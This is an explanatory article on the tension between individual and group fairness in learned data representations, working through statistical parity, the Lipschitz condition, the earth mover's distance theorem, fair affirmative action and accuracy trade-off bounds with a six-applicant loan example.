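# Individual and group fairness in learned representations: why they conflict and how methods try to satisfy both

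## What do individual fairness and group fairness ask of a learned representation?

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that recodes data about people so that later decisions do not discriminate against them. Banks, courts and employers use software that learns from past cases to predict who will repay a loan or commit another crime. Those cases reflect the prejudices of the people who decided them, and the software tends to repeat those prejudices. Some researchers correct the software while it learns and others correct its predictions afterwards, but fair representation learning changes the data before the software learns from it.

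The recoding has to meet some standard of fairness, and two standards dominate the literature. Group fairness is a family of requirements that some statistic of the decisions be equal across groups defined by a sensitive attribute, such as sex, race or age. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar decisions. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the field's first method, which aimed to meet both standards. Most people would probably want both from a lender, but the two can conflict.

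### The encoder, the producer and the vendor

A dataset describes each person with a list of numbers, x, such as age, income and years of schooling. An encoder is a function f, learned from data, that turns x into a new list, z = f(x), called the person's representation. Later predictors use z and have no access to x. Zemel and colleagues represent each person as a set of probabilities of belonging to each of several prototypes, which are something like typical customers. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) keeps the original columns but changes the values in them, so a loan officer could still read the result. In both approaches, the encoder should remove whatever reveals the sensitive attribute and keep as much of the rest as it can.

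Deleting the column for sex or race does not achieve this, because other columns reveal it. In the classic case, lenders who "redlined" certain neighbourhoods could discriminate by race without recording it. Computer scientists call such columns redundant encodings. A producer could delete every column that correlates with the sensitive attribute, but Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, warn that this might make the data far less useful for prediction.

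Who runs the encoder also matters. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) separates a trusted data owner from a vendor that nobody needs to trust. In its example from online advertising, a tracking network sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, and the bank Capital One used the segment to decide which credit card to show. If the network assigns the segments fairly, the bank can use them however it likes. McNamara and colleagues apply the idea to lending, with a credit bureau as data producer, a bank as vendor (they say "data user"; other papers say "data consumer"), and a government authority overseeing both. The bank profits from accurate predictions, which may be less fair, so there is good reason to make another party responsible for fairness.

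Fair representations can also reduce the work of auditing. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes a company whose leadership shares customer data with its engineering, sales and marketing teams. If each team trains its own model on the raw data, someone has to audit every model, but if one team produces a fair representation for all the others, the auditor can examine that instead. Sharing a representation also suits text and images, where, as *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) notes, one general representation can be used for many different tasks.

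The producer's promise is hard to keep. In *FARE* (2022), it covers any classifier a vendor might train, including one built to discriminate, so passing a single test is not enough. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that a vendor with a more powerful model than the producer's may recover the sensitive attribute from the representation. McNamara and colleagues add that a vendor who cares only about accuracy may even prefer to test with a weak predictor, because that makes the representation look fair.

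The representation must also be useful for tasks that nobody has named yet. Pouget and colleagues point out that if the producer tunes the encoder to one known task, such as predicting repayment, the encoder could reduce each person to a single yes or no without performing any worse on that task. The result would be nearly useless to teams working on other tasks.

### Six loan applicants

For example, six people apply for a loan, each with a credit score between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

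- Group A has scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.
- Group B has scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

The distance between two applicants is the difference between their scores. Group membership does not affect this distance, so the applicant with a score of 0.4 in group A and the one with a score of 0.4 in group B count as identical for the task.

Suppose the bank accepts each applicant with a probability equal to their score. The average acceptance rate is then (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.6 in group A and (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.4 in group B.

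### Statistical parity

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, is the group demand that matters most for representations. It requires the same distribution of decisions in every group. For a yes-or-no decision Ŷ, with Ŷ = 1 as the favourable answer, it reads:

P(Ŷ = 1 | group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group B)

Real systems rarely satisfy this exactly, so researchers report the parity gap, the absolute difference between the two groups' acceptance rates. The bank's rule above has a parity gap of 0.2. With more than two groups, Pouget and colleagues take the largest difference between any pair. Some regulators prefer a ratio. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has advocated an "80 percent rule", under which the lower acceptance rate should be at least four fifths of the higher one. The bank also fails this test, because 0.4 / 0.6 is about 67 percent.

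The main alternative among group criteria is equalized odds, proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). It requires equal acceptance rates only among people with the same true outcome, so repayers in A are compared with repayers in B, and defaulters in A with defaulters in B. Overall acceptance rates can therefore differ when the groups' base rates (the share of each group whose true label is favourable) differ.

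Hardt and colleagues prefer equalized odds, partly because a perfectly accurate predictor always satisfies it. But parity doesn't require the true outcomes, which a data producer may not have, for instance when the repayment records belong to the bank. McNamara and colleagues also note that parity may be safer where past decisions were biased, because it ignores those decisions.

A representation guarantees parity if its codes z have the same distribution in group A as in group B. Anything a vendor computes from z then has the same distribution in both groups too, so every vendor's decisions satisfy parity, whatever the vendor intends. Zemel and colleagues build this in by requiring that, for each prototype, a random member of group A have the same probability of being mapped to it as a random member of group B.

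McNamara and colleagues prove that when the two distributions only nearly match, no decision rule based on the representation can have a parity gap larger than 1 − 2e. Here e is the average of the error rates in group A and group B for the best possible predictor of the sensitive attribute from the representation. If that predictor does no better than a coin flip, e is 0.5 and the gap must be zero.

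To apply the bound to the six applicants, suppose the producer releases only their credit scores. One optimal rule for guessing an applicant's group from the score is to guess "group A" for scores of 0.6 and above and "group B" otherwise. This rule is wrong about one person in three in each group, so e = 1/3 and the gap cannot exceed 1/3. A bank that accepts everyone above 0.5 reaches this limit, because it accepts two of the three applicants in group A and one of the three in group B.

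### Individual fairness

Dwork and colleagues gave individual fairness its strict form, the Lipschitz condition. They let decisions be random, as the bank's are. Write M(x) for the probability that person x gets the loan and d(x, y) for the distance between persons x and y. The condition is that for every pair of people,

|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y)

where L is a fixed number. Dwork and colleagues set L to 1. The bank's rule passes exactly, because acceptance probabilities and scores differ by the same amount for every pair. A cut-off at 0.5 fails: applicants at 0.4 and 0.6 are only 0.2 apart, yet one is certain of a loan and the other certain of a refusal. This is why randomness comes in. Any hard line separates some people who are nearly alike, while probabilities can rise gradually. Some rule always passes, incidentally, since a bank can give everyone the same chance. The difficulty lies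 in finding a rule that passes and is also useful.

Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, work with a looser version, (ε, δ) individual fairness. It constrains only pairs that are close:

if d(x, y) ≤ ε, then |M(x) − M(y)| ≤ δ

People within ε of each other must receive outcomes within δ of each other, and the definition does not constrain outcomes for people further apart. A rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant L satisfies this one for any ε, with δ = Lε, but the reverse does not hold. In the loan example with ε = 0.1, the only pairs that close are the two applicants at 0.4 and the two at 0.6. The cut-off at 0.5 treats the members of each pair identically, so it passes with δ = 0. It fails if the condition has to hold for every possible applicant, as Benussi and colleagues insist it should, because it would split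 someone at 0.49 from someone at 0.51. Checking a rule on the people in a dataset is therefore a much weaker test than checking it on everyone who might apply.

Both versions presuppose a similarity measure, a distance that fixes how alike two people are for the task. The example supplied this measure, but in practice it is the hardest part of the approach, as Dwork and colleagues acknowledge. They imagine a regulator imposing the measure or a civil rights organisation proposing one, with the details public and open to revision. Later work tends to define the measure more mechanically. Benussi and colleagues list weighted distances that give the sensitive attribute a weight of zero, along with distances that also account for correlations between attributes. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) uses a human-readable rule under which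 two people are similar if they match on every categorical attribute except race and their numerical attributes, such as income, differ by no more than a set margin. Hardt and colleagues doubt that a suitable measure will be available in many cases, and give this as a reason to define fairness through outcomes.

Individual fairness means that a representation should give similar people similar codes. *iFair* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) defines this to mean that the distance between two people's codes should be within ε of the distance between their original records without the sensitive attributes.

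Even when two people have close codes, a vendor can draw a sharp line between them and accept only one. Ruoss and colleagues therefore involve both the producer and the vendor. For each person, the producer computes a box that contains the codes of everyone similar, and the vendor proves that its classifier returns the same answer throughout the box. Dwork and colleagues instead have the producer assign each person to a category at random, with probabilities that already satisfy the Lipschitz condition. The vendor sees only the category, so nothing it does with the category can break the condition. Parity is easier for the producer to guarantee because it needs no such precautions once the codes are distributed alike across groups.

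### Why each demand falls short alone

A decision-maker can satisfy parity and still discriminate by deliberately choosing unqualified members of a group. Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that wants an excuse to stop hiring from a minority. It interviews the right proportion of minority candidates but deliberately picks unqualified ones, then points to their failure. The bank could do the same with the six applicants by accepting those at 0.6 and 0.8 in group A and those at 0.2 and 0.4 in group B. Both groups would have an acceptance rate of two in three, so the parity gap would be zero. But the bank would have rejected the best applicant in group B, whose score equals that of someone it accepted in group A.

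Hardt and colleagues observe that the same pattern can arise without malice when a group supplies little training data, because the model then selects almost at random within that group. Lahoti and colleagues found something similar on Xing, a German job portal, when an employer searched for a "brand strategist". The top ten results passed a statistical test for gender balance. But a man with a work-experience score of 139 and an education score of 25 ranked fifth, while a woman with scores of 123 and 56 ranked thirtieth, further down than employers usually read.

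Individual fairness has the opposite weakness. It constrains how a rule treats similar people, so it does little when the groups themselves differ. Dwork and colleagues give an example about loan advertisements in which 100 people in a population of 1,000 belong to a minority. The similarity measure, which tracks credit scores, splits the population into two distant clusters. The low-score cluster holds 90 members of the minority and 90 of the majority, and the high-score cluster holds everyone else. An advertiser shows a good loan offer to the high-score cluster and a worse one to the low-score cluster.

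Similar people receive the same treatment, so the Lipschitz condition holds. But only 10 percent of the minority see the good offer, compared with 90 percent of the majority, so the parity gap is 0.8. A hostile advertiser could replace the worse offer with a message meant to drive customers away. It would then lose nearly all of its minority customers and keep most of the others, still without treating similar people differently.

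The gap among the six applicants is a mild version of the same problem. The largest possible gap depends on how far apart the groups are under the similarity measure. Dwork and colleagues state this relationship as a theorem. The measure may also reflect old injustice. If past discrimination lowered group B's credit scores, a rule that faithfully follows the scores passes the harm on. Because of problems like these, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* that neither individual nor group fairness is enough on its own.

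### How experiments measure the two, and on what data

Experiments usually report the parity gap for groups and the consistency score for individuals. Zemel and colleagues introduced the consistency score, written yNN. It takes each person, finds the k people with the most similar records, and checks how far the predictions differ:

yNN = 1 − (1 / (N · k)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ|

Here i runs over all N people, j runs over the k nearest neighbours of person i, and ŷ is the prediction. This version is from Lahoti and colleagues, who corrected a small error in the original formula and ignored the sensitive attributes when finding neighbours. A score of 1 means everyone receives the same prediction as their neighbours.

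Suppose the bank accepts applicants with a probability equal to their score, and k is 1. The two applicants at 0.4 are each other's nearest neighbour and have the same chance of a loan, so each contributes a difference of 0, as do the two at 0.6. The applicants at 0.2 and 0.8 have nearest neighbours at 0.4 and 0.6 respectively, so each contributes 0.2. The differences add up to 0.4, and yNN = 1 − 0.4 / 6, or about 0.93. Because yNN is an average, it can stay high even when a few similar applicants have very different chances of a loan, whereas the Lipschitz condition must hold for every pair.

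Four datasets recur in the experiments. Le Quy and colleagues report the sizes below, and *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) describes the origins of Adult and COMPAS.

| Dataset | Who is in it | What the model predicts | Usual sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (also "Census Income") | 48,842 respondents to a US population survey of March 1994 | Income above $50,000 | Sex |
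| German Credit | 1,000 bank customers in Germany, 1973–1975 | Good or bad credit risk | Age or sex |
| COMPAS | 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 2013–2014, whom a commercial program scored for risk | A new offence within two years | Race |
| LSAC (also "Law School") | 20,798 US law students, 1991 | Passing the bar exam | Race or sex |

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counted 118 articles that use the Adult dataset, 81 that use COMPAS, 35 that use German Credit and 17 that use the law school data. Benítez-Peña and colleagues found that most methods for combining individual and group fairness still rely on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, and they question how well the findings generalize to images or text.

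The difference in base rates between groups varies considerably across these datasets. In Adult, Lahoti and colleagues report that 12 percent of women and 31 percent of men earn over $50,000, so a perfect predictor would have a parity gap of 0.19. In German Credit, with age as the sensitive attribute, the two groups' rates are 67 and 72 percent, so a perfect predictor would come within 0.05 of parity.

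## When does treating similar people alike produce equal outcomes for groups?

A rule that treats similar people alike will accept two groups at about the same rate if the groups contain much the same kinds of people. If the groups differ, the rates may differ too. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Dwork and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, the largest gap in acceptance rates that the Lipschitz condition allows equals the distance between the two groups under the similarity measure. They also proposed a way to force parity when that distance is large.

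### The best rule a vendor can have

Many rules satisfy the Lipschitz condition, and the similarity measure alone does not settle which one to use. One advertiser may be looking for customers with good credit and another for customers with poor credit, and both can work with the same measure. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the vendor specify a loss for each person x and outcome a, meaning what it costs the vendor to give x that outcome. They then look for the rule with the lowest average loss:

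minimize the average over all people x of Σₐ μₓ(a) · loss(x, a)

subject to D(μₓ, μᵧ) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y

Here μₓ(a) is the probability that person x receives outcome a, and D measures how much two people's probabilities differ. The simplest choice for D is the statistical distance, which is half the sum of |μₓ(a) − μᵧ(a)| over all outcomes. For a yes-or-no decision, this equals |M(x) − M(y)|, so the constraint is the Lipschitz condition with L = 1.

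The average loss and the constraints are all weighted sums of the unknown probabilities, so this is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently even with many unknowns. The solution covers only the people in the programme. Dwork and colleagues leave as a further challenge how to extend it to new cases, such as someone who applies next week.

Suppose the bank breaks even at a score of 0.5, so that accepting one of the six loan applicants with score s earns s − 0.5 and rejecting them earns nothing. With no fairness constraint, the bank would accept everyone above 0.5 and earn 0.5 in total. Under the Lipschitz condition, its highest possible expected profit is 0.22, which it can earn by accepting each applicant with a probability equal to their score. The bank's rule from the earlier example is therefore a solution to the linear programme. The bank loses more than half its profit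 because it can no longer accept everyone who scores 0.6 while rejecting everyone who scores 0.4.

Randomness is unavoidable here. Duke University's *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) notes that if every two people are less than 1 apart, the only non-random rule that passes treats everybody the same. Two different certain outcomes have a statistical distance of 1, which is more than the condition allows. The lecture adds that the guarantee holds only before the draw. Two identical applicants have the same chance of a loan, but one may get it and the other may not.

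Dwork and colleagues consider a second choice for D, which compares probabilities by their ratio. If one person has a 1 percent chance of getting a loan and another has a 2 percent chance, the statistical distance is 0.01, but the second person is twice as likely to get it. The ratio version comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a database without revealing much about any one person in it.

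### What the vendor can do afterwards

The Lipschitz condition still holds after any later processing of the outcome, so a vendor who sees only a randomly assigned category cannot violate it.

For example, suppose a producer places one person in three market segments with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The statistical distance between them is 0.1. If the vendor offers its best card only to the first segment, the two people see it with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. If it offers the card to the first two segments, both see it with probability 0.8. No choice of segments produces a difference above 0.1, because the vendor can merge segments but cannot tell apart two people in the same one.

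This makes the framework a way of building representations. In *Approaches to Fair Classification*, Pitassi and Zemel (2019) describe the category as the person's representation and assume that nobody can audit the vendor, so all the fairness has to come from the first step.

This result holds, however, only if the vendor's decision about a person depends solely on that person's category. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows how fairness can fail when two advertisers compete for one slot on a web page. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job but have very different shopping habits. A job advertiser bids for each of them with probability 0.5. A grocery service bids for the first with probability 0.8 and for the second with probability 0.2, and it wins whenever both advertisers bid. The first person then sees the job advertisement with probability 0.2 × 0.5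 = 0.1, and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Each advertiser treats similar people alike by its own measure, but the two equally qualified people have different chances of seeing the job advertisement. Dwork and Ilvento propose picking one advertiser at random and then applying only that advertiser's rule.

A similar problem arises when a later decision depends on who else got through an earlier one. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, consider a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. The company could give similar candidates the same chance of being hired but nearly always put minority hires on a team with someone more qualified, so that they would seldom be promoted. Even with only two stages, the difference in how similar people fare can be arbitrarily large.

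### The earth mover's distance

To find the largest gap that a Lipschitz rule can produce, Dwork and colleagues measure how far apart the groups are. Think of each group as a pile of earth, with an equal share of the earth at each member's position. The earth mover's distance is the least average distance that the earth has to travel to turn one pile into the other. In symbols, a transport plan h(x, y) gives the amount that moves from x to y, and the earth mover's distance is the lowest possible value of

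Σ h(x, y) · d(x, y)

over all plans that start with one group's distribution and end with the other's.

Group B has scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and group A has scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Each applicant holds a third of their group's earth, and the work of moving earth is the amount moved times the distance. One plan moves every member of group B up by 0.2, which takes 3 × (1/3 × 0.2) = 0.2 units of work. Another leaves the earth at 0.4 and 0.6 in place and moves the third at 0.2 to 0.8, which takes 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2. No plan can take less, because the groups' average scores differ by 0.2 and a plan cannot change the average by more than the work it takes. The earth mover's distance is therefore 0.2.

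The central theorem of the paper has two parts:

- If d is a metric, no Lipschitz rule has a parity gap larger than the earth mover's distance between the groups.
- If, in addition, no two people are more than 1 apart, some Lipschitz rule has a gap of exactly that size.

A metric is a distance that is the same in both directions and never gets shorter by going through a third person. Differences between credit scores are a metric, and no two of the six applicants are more than 0.6 apart, so both parts apply. The gap between groups A and B under any Lipschitz rule is therefore at most 0.2. Accepting by score produces a gap of exactly 0.2, and the cut-off at 0.5 can exceed this limit only because it violates the Lipschitz condition.

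### Why the theorem holds

The first part follows from any transport plan. Take a Lipschitz rule M and a plan h that moves group A's distribution to group B's. Then

parity gap = |Σ h(x, y) · (M(x) − M(y))| ≤ Σ h(x, y) · d(x, y)

The equality holds because the amounts leaving each x add up to that person's share of group A, and the amounts arriving at each y add up to that person's share of group B. The inequality comes from applying the Lipschitz condition to each pair. In the loan example, the first plan pairs 0.8 with 0.6, 0.6 with 0.4, and 0.4 with 0.2. Within each pair, the chances of a loan can differ by at most 0.2, so the groups' averages can't differ by more than 0.2. Every plan gives an upper limit on the gap, and the plan with the smallest average distance between paired people gives the lowest limit.

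Dwork and colleagues use linear-programming duality to show that some rule reaches that ceiling. Finding the Lipschitz rule with the largest gap is a linear programme, with one unknown for each person, M(x), and one constraint for each ordered pair, M(x) − M(y) ≤ d(x, y). Every linear programme has a dual, in which the constraints become unknowns and the unknowns become constraints. The dual here has an unknown amount of earth to move, h(x, y), for each pair and a constraint for each person, which balances the earth that arrives against the earth that leaves. Solving it gives the transport plan with the smallest total of amount moved times distance, summed over all pairs. A standard theorem guarantees that a linear programme and its dual have the same optimal value, so the largest gap equals this smallest total.

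This step requires the distances to form a metric and to be at most 1. The dual allows earth to travel through other people, but in a metric such detours never shorten the trip. The limit of 1 ensures that the solution consists of probabilities. The gap depends only on differences between values of M, so one can shift them all until the lowest is 0. If no two people are more than 1 apart, the highest is then at most 1. Without this limit, the groups could be 3 apart, while no parity gap can exceed 1.

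Dwork and colleagues prove the theorem for yes-or-no decisions and then show that allowing more outcomes does not raise the upper bound on the parity gap. The theorem therefore also applies to a representation with many categories. If a producer assigns the categories by a Lipschitz rule, no vendor who relies on them can have a parity gap above the earth mover's distance, whatever the vendor decides. For the ratio version of D, the earth mover's distance is still an upper bound, but Dwork and colleagues leave open how large the gap can actually be.

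### Similar groups and distant groups

When two groups have the same distribution under the similarity measure, the earth mover's distance between them is zero, and every rule that meets the Lipschitz condition for individual fairness also satisfies group parity. When the distributions are close, every such rule satisfies parity approximately.

Groups with the same average score can still get different outcomes. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group score 0.3 and half score 0.7. Both groups average 0.5, but the earth mover's distance between them is 0.2. A lender looking for customers with middling scores could produce a gap of 0.2 between the groups' average outcomes without breaking the Lipschitz condition.

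The gap in outcomes can be much larger when the groups are far apart. In the loan advertisement example, 90 percent of the minority and 10 percent of the majority are in the low-score cluster. If the clusters are 1 apart and people within a cluster are practically identical, turning one group's distribution into the other's means moving 80 percent of its mass a distance of 1. The earth mover's distance is therefore 0.8, which equals the gap that the advertiser produced.

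The theorem sets an upper limit on the gap, so a Lipschitz rule may well have a smaller one. But a vendor's interests can lead it to choose a rule with a gap near the limit. Among the six applicants, every rule that earns the bank its best profit of 0.22 has a gap of exactly 0.2, because each raises the chance of a loan as steeply with the score as the condition permits.

A related result applies to predictions of numbers, such as a student's grades. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) connects the Lipschitz condition and the earth mover's distance to accuracy parity, the requirement that predictions be about equally accurate in each group. It suggests keeping the predictor Lipschitz while learning a representation that brings the groups closer together. But bringing the groups together also changes the distances between people, so a predictor that is Lipschitz on the new representation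 may not be Lipschitz on the original data.

### Fair affirmative action

If the groups are far apart, adding parity as another constraint can leave a decision-maker with no useful solution. Dwork and colleagues return to the loan advertisements, but now place the whole minority in the low-score cluster. Let p be the chance of seeing the good offer in that cluster and q the chance in the other. The minority's rate is p, while the majority's is a weighted average of p and q because it has members in both clusters. The rates are equal only if p = q, which means everyone has the same chance regardless of credit score.

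Dwork and colleagues propose an alternative they call fair affirmative action, which requires parity and keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group but relaxes it between groups. They relax it there because preferential treatment by definition treats members of the two groups differently, and because the similarity measure may be less reliable across groups than within them.

1. Match each member of the protected group to members of the other group at random, with probabilities chosen to make the average distance between partners as small as possible. Similar members of the protected group must have similar matching probabilities, as the Lipschitz condition requires. Overall, every member of the other group must be an equally likely partner, up to a small tolerance.
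2. Solve the original linear programme for the other group alone. Each member of the protected group then receives whatever decision their randomly chosen partner would receive. Since a decision about one person now also affects the people matched to them, the vendor's loss for that person includes a share of the loss for those people.

Group B is the protected group here, and the tolerance is zero. The transport plan with the least total movement, which moves everyone up by 0.2, is not allowed because it would match the applicants at 0.2 and 0.4 to different partners with certainty. That is a statistical distance of 1 for two people who are only 0.2 apart, so the matching has to be more gradual. The table shows one of the best solutions and the resulting chances of a loan if the bank accepts members of group A with a probability equal to their score.

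| Score in group B | Chance of partner at 0.4 | Chance of partner at 0.6 | Chance of partner at 0.8 | Chance of a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8/15 | 5/15 | 2/15 | 0.52 |
| 0.4 | 5/15 | 5/15 | 5/15 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 2/15 | 5/15 | 8/15 | 0.68 |

The average chance in group B is now 0.6, the same as in group A, so parity holds exactly. The Lipschitz condition also holds within group B, where people 0.2 apart have chances that differ by 0.08. The condition holds by the result about later processing, because each decision depends only on the partner. The bank's expected profit drops from 0.22 to about 0.11.

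The condition fails for some pairs of people in different groups. An applicant with a score of 0.4, for example, has a 60 percent chance of a loan in group B but a 40 percent chance in group A. The size of a violation is the amount by which the difference in treatment between two people exceeds the distance between them. Dwork and colleagues prove that each protected group member's largest violation with anyone in the other group, averaged over the protected group, is no more than the average distance between partners from the first step. In the example, that distance is about 0.22 and the average violation is about 0.07. The limit applies only to the average, so one person can fare much worse than it suggests.

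The matching step ties each person to partners who are as similar as possible. This protects against a hostile vendor choosing the wrong members of the protected group, for instance by giving the group's weaker applicants the better chances. A simpler approach that drops the Lipschitz condition between groups and requires parity would let the vendor do this again.

Dwork and colleagues also mention another approach, adjusting the similarity measure itself. On one view of affirmative action, scores understate the potential of people who had fewer opportunities, so the strongest members of one group should count as similar to the strongest members of the other. Some college admissions offices do something like this when they add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. If the bank adds 0.2 to every score in group B, the two groups have identical score distributions, and accepting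 by the adjusted score satisfies both demands. Whether the adjustment is justified depends on whether the adjusted measure is the right one, which can't be settled mathematically. The construction also doesn't cover overlapping protected groups, such as women and members of a racial minority, which Dwork and colleagues leave for future work.

### Two applicants with the same data

The conflict is easiest to see with two people who differ only in their group. The distance between the two applicants at 0.4 is zero. The Lipschitz condition therefore requires

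|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ L · 0 = 0

for any L, however large. Any correction that gives one of them a better chance because of their group violates the condition, and loosening the constant does not help.

Corrections of this kind are common. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (Xu and Strohmer, 2024) describes one for predicting students' grades. It replaces the predictions for a man and a woman at the same percentile of their own groups with the average of the two. With the loan scores, the lowest applicant in each group would get a chance of 0.3, the middle one 0.5 and the highest one 0.7. Parity holds, but a score of 0.4 is the lowest in group A and the middle one in group B, so the two applicants at 0.4 get chances of 0.3 and 0.5. A halfway correction gives them 0.35 and 0.45, which still violates the condition.

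Xu and Strohmer prove this more generally for corrections that achieve parity with the smallest change to the predictions, measured by squared error. If the original predictions violate parity, and the correction is defined for every possible prediction in every group, then neither the full correction nor any partial one satisfies the Lipschitz condition for any constant. Adding random noise that averages out to zero does not help, because the two people's average outcomes still differ. The looser (ε, δ) version of individual fairness permits identical people to receive different outcomes as long as the difference is no more than δ, so the averaged loan chances pass if δ is 0.2.

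The same thing happens with cut-offs. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) discusses the COMPAS risk scores, where a single cut-off classifies defendants with equal scores alike but separate cut-offs for each group do not. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) describes a hypothetical employer whose software favours men. After the employer corrects the software, a man turned down for an interview complains that women with very similar qualifications were invited.

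Decisions can always satisfy both group and individual fairness if they don't have to be any good, although Wu and colleagues conclude that group fairness may cause "unavoidable damage to individual fairness". For example, a bank that gives everyone the same chance of a loan has no parity gap and treats all similar people alike. So does a college that rejects every applicant. Fleisher (2021) gives this example in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* and notes that applicants able to succeed there could rightly call this unfair. Xu and Strohmer exclude such rules by considering only corrections that keep the predictions as accurate as possible.

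Giving everyone the same chance would earn the bank nothing, because the six scores average 0.5. The bank can do slightly better while still meeting both demands if it ignores group membership and accepts applicants at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, respectively. This rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition, gives both groups an acceptance rate of 0.5, and earns the bank an expected profit of 0.04. But the applicant at 0.2 has a better chance than those at 0.4, and the applicant at 0.8 has a worse chance than those at 0.6.

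The bank cannot use this option if it requires that a higher score never lower an applicant's chance. Both groups have one applicant at 0.4 and one at 0.6, and the Lipschitz condition requires the same chance for the same score. Parity then holds only if the remaining two applicants, at 0.2 and 0.8, have the same chance as each other. Since chances cannot fall as scores rise, everyone in between must also have that chance, so the bank must again use a lottery.

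## What must be given up to have both and still predict well?

A lottery satisfies both individual and group fairness but predicts nothing. A decision-maker who also wants accurate predictions has to give something up, and parity alone already reduces accuracy. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a minimum for this loss that holds for every encoder.

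### What parity alone costs

Take a yes-or-no prediction, and let a group's error rate be the share of its members whose prediction differs from their true label. If the predictions satisfy parity, then

error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ |base rate in A − base rate in B|

Within a group, the acceptance rate and the base rate can differ by no more than the error rate, because correct predictions add equally to both. Parity gives both groups the same acceptance rate, and the distances from that rate to the two base rates add up to at least the difference between the base rates. The two groups' error rates must therefore add up to at least that difference. This holds however the predictions were made, so it covers any encoder, any predictor that uses its output, and predictors that use the raw data.

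In the Adult dataset, as Zhao and Gordon prepared it, 31.0 percent of men and 11.3 percent of women earn over $50,000. Under parity, the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 19.7 percentage points, so at least one group must have an error rate of about 10 percent or more. This holds even for a vendor who knows everyone's income. The vendor could accept 31.0 percent of each group, making no errors on men but wrongly accepting 19.7 percent of women, or accept 11.3 percent of each group, wrongly rejecting 19.7 percent of men but making no errors on women. Men make up 67 percent of the data, so the overall error is about 6 percent in the first case and 13 percent in the second, and a vendor who looks only at overall error would choose the first, where all the mistakes fall on women, the smaller group.

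"Error" here means disagreement with the recorded labels. Where the labels reflect past prejudice, some disagreements may be improvements. Favier and Calders (2024), in *Cherry on the Cake*, cite research in which biased training data made the trade-off look worse than it was. In that research, fair models did better at predicting the unbiased data.

If parity holds only approximately, the minimum sum of the error rates falls by the size of the parity gap. With a gap of 0.1 on Adult, the error rates must add up to at least 0.097. Zhao and Gordon also prove a version for representations, in which the minimum falls by the total variation distance between the two groups' codes. This distance is the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that fall in any one set of codes. It equals 1 − 2e, the limit on the parity gap from McNamara and colleagues. A producer who knows how well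 the best predictor can guess the sensitive attribute from the codes therefore knows how large any future vendor's parity gap can get and how small its errors can get.

Real predictors make more errors than the minimum because they don't know the true labels. In Zhao and Gordon's test on Adult, an encoder strongly trained to hide sex raised the sum of the two groups' error rates from 0.275, with no fairness measure, to 0.360, and reduced the parity gap from 0.189 to 0.028. In the journal version, Zhao and Gordon (2022) show that the bound is tight by constructing a randomised rule that satisfies parity with the fewest possible errors, though the construction requires the most accurate possible predictor. With more than two groups, there is no simple formula for the minimum, but a linear programme can compute it.

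### The least costly correction

The bound applies to groups and does not cover how similar people are treated. Xu and Strohmer study that question for a bank, school or court that wants to correct its existing predictions. They measure the loss from a correction as the mean squared change in the predictions.

The way to reach parity with the least loss of accuracy is to move every group's predictions to one shared distribution, the Wasserstein barycentre. This is a kind of average of the groups' distributions, chosen to have the smallest average squared distance from them, with each group weighted by its size. The distance is like the earth mover's distance, but it squares the length of each move.

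Squaring the distances breaks the tie between the two transport plans for the six loan applicants. Under the ordinary earth mover's distance, shifting all of group B up by 0.2 and moving only the applicant at 0.2 to 0.8 both give 0.2. With squared distances, the shift gives 0.2² = 0.04 and the single long move gives 1/3 × 0.6² = 0.12. Several short moves give a smaller total than one long move of the same combined length, so for predictions on a single scale the best plan pairs people by rank, the lowest in one group with the lowest in the other. The barycentre is therefore the averaging by rank that gave the applicants 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Everyone moves by 0.1, so the mean squared change is 0.01.

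The relative sizes of the groups affect how far each group's scores move. If group A made up 90 percent of applicants, with the same spread of scores, the shared values would be 0.38, 0.58 and 0.78. Each member of group A would lose 0.02, and each member of group B would gain 0.18.

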